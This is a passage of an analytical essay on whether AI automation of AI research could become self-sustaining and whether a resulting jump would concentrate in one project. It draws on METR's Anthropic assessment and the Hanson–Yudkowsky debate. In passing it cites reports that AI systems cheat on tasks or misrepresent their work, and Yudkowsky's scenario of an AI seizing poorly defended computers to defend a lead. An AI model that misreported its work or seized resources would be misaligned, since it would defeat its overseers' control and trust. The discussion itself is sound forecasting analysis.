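Better data would help more than further analysis of these 27 observations. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

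### The 15% threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much better AI has to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Past models suggest that the score rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows by a factor of 2.7. One extra point therefore takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, if training uses no more computing power. The condition is

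r × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per point) > 1

The value of r is set at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each extra point then has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

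The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. The fourfold figure also covers only the productivity of people, who are one part of research. If their work has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold gain raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

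The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r.

| Value of r | Basis | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | computer chess | 19% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 15% |
| 1.26 | computer vision | 12% |
| 1.89 | language models | 8% |

With the estimate of r for language models, 9% would be enough. The calculation therefore can't rule out that the loop already sustains itself, although the more cautious reading of the survey makes this unlikely.

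Cunningham and colleagues expect the return on capability to rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. There is already some sign of this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which reports that Anthropic staff informally put their productivity gain at about twelvefold by November. If we take both reports at face value, a rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15% threshold as long as the models gained no more than about seven points in the meantime, but the same doubts about self-reports apply.

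### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time it takes. By its count, the share of this work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of approved code had passed 80% by May, so the share of code overstates how much of the overall work AI can do.

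Google also reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. These reports measure how much the companies use AI, not how well it does the work. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

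It is less clear how well AI can decide what to research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study in which AI's research ideas were rated highly relative to people's, and another that found AI weak at both judging ideas and carrying them out. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in.

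AI does a large and growing share of the work, but these figures don't measure how much faster the models improve, because the remaining work may limit progress.

### Whether progress has become faster

The most direct evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They found that the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

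Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than others do. METR staff settled on about 2 but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so progress on tasks without them may have sped up by a different amount.

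METR staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

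Anthropic was more cautious in public, describing the acceleration in August as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

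Anthropic also has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that it already has. Meeting the threshold doesn't require the loop to sustain itself.

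The best evidence of faster progress across the industry is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task AI can complete. Chan and colleagues report that it used to double about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. The change began before AI systems did much of the research, so it is weak evidence that AI caused the speedup. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms account for only 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest.

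Progress has probably sped up at Anthropic, and the most likely main cause is AI. It is too early to conclude the same about the whole industry, because METR's assessment covered only one company and the growth in time horizons elsewhere may come more from computing power than from AI's help with research.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

The doubling at Anthropic counts against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's test. If thinking were useless without more experiments, AI assistance could hardly explain most of the acceleration, unless Anthropic also found a way to run many more large experiments.

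But diminishing returns also seem to be strong. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Capability depends on the computing power used in training as well as on algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of the amount of thinking, so AI must have made researchers four to nine times as productive.

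Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that sustaining a doubled pace today requires very roughly a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report, but the agreement is weak support because both numbers are so rough. If both are right, a roughly tenfold gain in productivity has only doubled the pace of progress.

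Cotra thinks the gains could still compound very quickly as AI improves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is a good reason to take a further speed-up seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the loop would sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the period. METR staff ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but they could not observe what would have happened without any growth.

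METR's main estimate is a ratio of the average pace of progress in two periods. A single jump in late 2025 could produce the same ratio as a pace that is still rising, but only a rising pace would suggest that each improvement is making the next one come sooner. To tell which happened, we would need to see whether the pace keeps increasing over several more generations of models, and how much of the increase remains after allowing for new computers and staff.

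The published evidence therefore doesn't establish that the loop sustains itself. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that it probably didn't in the period up to Claude Opus 4.8, but a plausible change in r would reverse that result, and AI's contribution has grown since then.

Even if returns are too low to sustain acceleration, automating AI research could still make algorithms much more efficient. Suppose that full automation doubles the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, r is 0.8 and λ is ½. With computing power fixed, each doubling of efficiency then cuts that growth rate by about 8%. Efficiency would double eight times, a 256-fold gain, before growth fell back to its rate before automation.

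## Would a jump concentrate in one project or spread through the economy?

A 256-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency would have very different effects if one company had it than if every developer did. The earlier transitions give some idea of what to expect, because the first group pulled much further ahead in some than in others.

### Who gained from the earlier transitions

Hanson compared past transitions in *History of Transition Inequality*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, mainly by how many later people descended from the first group.

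Modern humans almost completely replaced their rivals. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading into Europe, and most people outside Africa now get only about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

Farmers gained less. Hanson estimated that 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali came from invading farmers, and the rest from locals who learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Ancient DNA has since shown more displacement in Europe than this suggests. Europe's first farmers descended mostly from Anatolian migrants, though they mixed with local foragers over the following millennia.

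The industrial revolution brought an even smaller gain in descendants. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubts that more than half of people today descend from that population. He puts the gain at less than 2.5-fold, although half divided by 18% is about 2.8.

| Transition | Later ancestry from the first group | Time before others followed |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans | about 98% in most people outside Africa | never, because the others died out |
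| Farming | 20–50% by Hanson's estimate, more among Europe's first farmers | about 2,500 years from Greece to Britain |
| Industry | at most half of the world, from 18% | about 60 years from Britain to the United States and Japan |

The last figure comes from Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's estimated starting dates.

Ancestry is a poor measure of the gains from industry, because richer families came to have fewer children. One reader of Hanson's post objected that power matters more than ancestry, and Hanson grants that Western Europe gained more in output than in descendants. Industrial countries also used their lead to conquer or control much of the world before it could catch up. The record therefore supports a decline in how far the first group replaced others, but not a similar decline in how much power it gained.

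### Why later innovations spread more widely

Hanson offers three explanations in *Outside View of Singularity*, another post on Overcoming Bias.

One explanation is that if a lead lasts for a fixed number of doubling times, leaders in a faster-growing economy have fewer generations in which to replace their neighbours. The hunting economy took about 9,000 human generations to double and the farming economy about 36, while the modern economy doubles in less than one. Hanson notes that this explanation depends on generation times. It therefore gives little reassurance about AI, because a developer can copy an AI system in minutes.

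Another is that innovations have become easier to copy. Early humans could not pass a better brain on to chimpanzees, so the improvement spread only as humans multiplied. Foragers could watch farmers at work, and manufacturers could study a rival's machines.

Finally, people now depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because its neighbours were part of the same economy. Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders.

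From these trends, Hanson expected the next transition to produce only moderate inequality. A reader replied that farming and industry were hard to keep secret, but a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers. The objection is serious because an innovation that outsiders can't examine spreads much more slowly.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson extended his explanations into a list of conditions that affect how far one competitor can outdo the rest. Leaders gain more if early wins help them win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. They gain less if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if firms need each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but added that leads also grow when a competitor can quickly use its own output to improve itself. The two therefore disagreed mainly about which conditions would apply to AI.

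### UberTool

Hanson tested the idea of a local jump with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work.

Suppose UberTool produces $1 billion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion. Its output has to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world's. If each doubling takes a year, the company must keep its secrets for 17 years while employees leave, customers study its products and suppliers raise their prices. If each doubling takes a week, it needs only four months. Catching up this way therefore requires a short loop that doesn't run out of improvements, few outside suppliers and good secrecy.

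The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson attributed this to the fact that the small improvements that tools depend on usually come from a large community of builders and users, not from one team.

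Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The team could not use its tools to improve its chips or electricity supply, because it bought both from others, and the tools did not improve anyone's brain. He doubted that Engelbart could have succeeded even by making the chips himself. The case is good evidence against expecting a group to take over just because it has excellent tools, but weaker evidence about a system that can do all the research on its own successor.

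Hanson also thought futurists exaggerate how self-sufficient a new technology can be. For example, they imagine independent colonies in space, although nobody has much interest in building easier ones under the sea. He argued that, similarly, a small group could take over through its own research only if progress in its field did not depend on advances elsewhere.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* turns this question into a choice between trade and self-improvement. An AI's intelligence depends on its algorithms S, which it develops privately, and its hardware H, which it has to buy:

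intelligence = S^α · H^β

The AI does best by spending a share α/(α + β) of its effort on algorithms and the rest on earning money for hardware. If α and β are equal, it spends half its effort on each, whatever the price of hardware. Even a secretive project would therefore have to earn money in the wider economy, unless investors paid for its hardware and let it spend all its effort on algorithms. If developers sold or shared their algorithms, others could use them to build an equally good AI, and a single winner would be unlikely.

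### Yudkowsky's case for a local jump

Yudkowsky argued that AI systems would find it hard to trade improvements. Two systems with different designs would store the concept of an apple in different forms, so neither could simply install the other's knowledge. A system could apply an improvement to its own code, or to its copies, much more easily than it could sell it to a system built differently.

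He also expected short loops to make races unstable. A laboratory that improves a battery by 50% still has to work out how to manufacture it, which gives rivals time to respond. But if emulated human brains do the research at 10,000 times human speed, a 50-minute lead gives them almost a year of extra working time, which they can use to become even faster.

Hanson answered that new technologies usually start with many incompatible designs and then converge on a few standards. Groups that share those standards can accumulate improvements, and they usually beat loners who start from scratch. He also thought an AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge as well as a good design.

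AI has developed more as Hanson expected on these points. Most leading language models use variants of the same transformer design and learn from overlapping collections of text. As Yudkowsky predicted, developers still can't generally copy a skill directly from one model to another, but they can train one model on another's answers. Secrecy and the cost of computers now look like larger barriers than incompatible designs.

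Contributors to the debate also disagreed about whether a leading project would keep its AI to itself. Carl Shulman argued that a project with the only cheap AI workers would get far more research for its money than anyone else, and would lose this advantage if it sold the technology. Hanson pointed out that a project using its AI workers internally forgoes the revenue it could earn by renting them out. James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could raise money to compensate. Such a rival could use the money to buy computers, but not to buy a method that the leader refused to sell.

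Hanson says he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change Hanson's view of intelligence, and important design differences between human and other primate brains would also influence him.

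### Two projects six months apart

Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all. Suppose two projects improve their algorithmic efficiency along the same path, but one starts six months later. The gap depends on how many times the leader doubles its efficiency in six months:

leader ÷ follower = 2^(leader's doublings in the past six months)

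If efficiency doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead always has twice the follower's efficiency. A follower with twice as many computers could therefore match the leader.

Now suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. With t as the number of months since the leader started,

leader ÷ follower = ((24 − t + lag) / (24 − t))^2.4

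The last column below adds leakage, so that the follower learns everything the leader discovers three months later.

| Months since the leader started | Constant doubling time, six-month lag | Shrinking doubling times, six-month lag | Shrinking doubling times, leaks after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 21 | 2 | 14 | 5.3 |

By month 21, a follower that receives no leaks needs 14 times as many computers to match the leader. Leaks reduce the gap but don't stop it from widening. To keep the ratio at 2, the leak delay would have to fall to four months by month 12, two months by month 18 and one month by month 21. Leaks through departing employees or published papers are unlikely to speed up that much.

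This curve reaches infinity at month 24, so growth must depart from it before then. If growth settles into a fast exponential, the ratio between leader and follower stops increasing. If the leader reaches a limit on efficiency, the follower reaches the same limit six months later and the gap closes. A large lead may therefore be temporary, and its importance depends on what the leader can do while it lasts. Yudkowsky suggested, for example, that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against rivals.

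### Current gaps between developers

The best public evidence on how quickly others catch up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 8 points corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective computing power. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has changed little. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

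The gap is larger on some other measures. Barry found a lag of six to seven months on hacking and computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI institute found a similar lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the shorter lags may understate the gap.

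Leads among the closed developers have also been short-lived. OpenAI was almost six months behind the steady trend in Epoch's index in September 2024 and slightly ahead of it that December. Part of this change is due to the timing of releases.

Rivals can also rediscover a secret method. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, but did not publish the details of its training. By January 2025, DeepSeek had built a comparable model and published its weights and a description of its training.

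So far this looks much more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. But the lags come from a period when people still did most of the research, and a lag of a few months would matter more if progress were faster. At twice the old pace, a four-month lag represents eight months of progress at the old pace. If only the leader sped up, a four-month lead would grow to 16 months within a year, measured at the follower's pace. METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled makes this possibility worth considering, though rivals may have sped up too.

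A lag in months also measures only how long ago a closed model reached the open model's score. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and the lag could not be used to tell how long open models would take to close that nine-point gap.

Public comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. If a leader uses its best model internally for three months before release and its rival releases at once, a four-month gap between their public releases means the leader had the capability seven months earlier.

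Companies might hold models back for longer if AI greatly sped up their research. Releasing a model earns money, but it also lets rivals use the model and train on its answers. If a leader stopped releasing its best systems, rivals would lose one of the main ways they have kept up, and its lead could grow even if the gap between publicly released models stayed small.

### Sharing among AI systems and with people

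Rapid progress across many AI projects could still leave most people behind. People can't install a better algorithm in their own brains the way foragers could learn to farm. Yudkowsky expected that in an economy of AI systems trading improvements, humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in". An AI that thought thousands of times faster than a person would have little reason to explain its work to people in exchange for their slow and unreliable help.

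Hanson expected people to benefit as owners and investors even if they could no longer compete as workers. In his scenario, emulated human brains respect human property because attacking it would threaten the institutions that keep peace among the emulations.

Shulman objected that competition would leave most emulations at subsistence level, with their owners replacing whole groups of them whenever better workers became available. The emulations would be more numerous and capable than their owners, so the owners could keep their wealth only if the emulations were extraordinarily obedient. But an owner with workers that obedient could also use them to seize power. This objection applies less to AI systems that have no wish to survive, but someone could still use obedient systems to seize power, and competition between developers would not prevent that.
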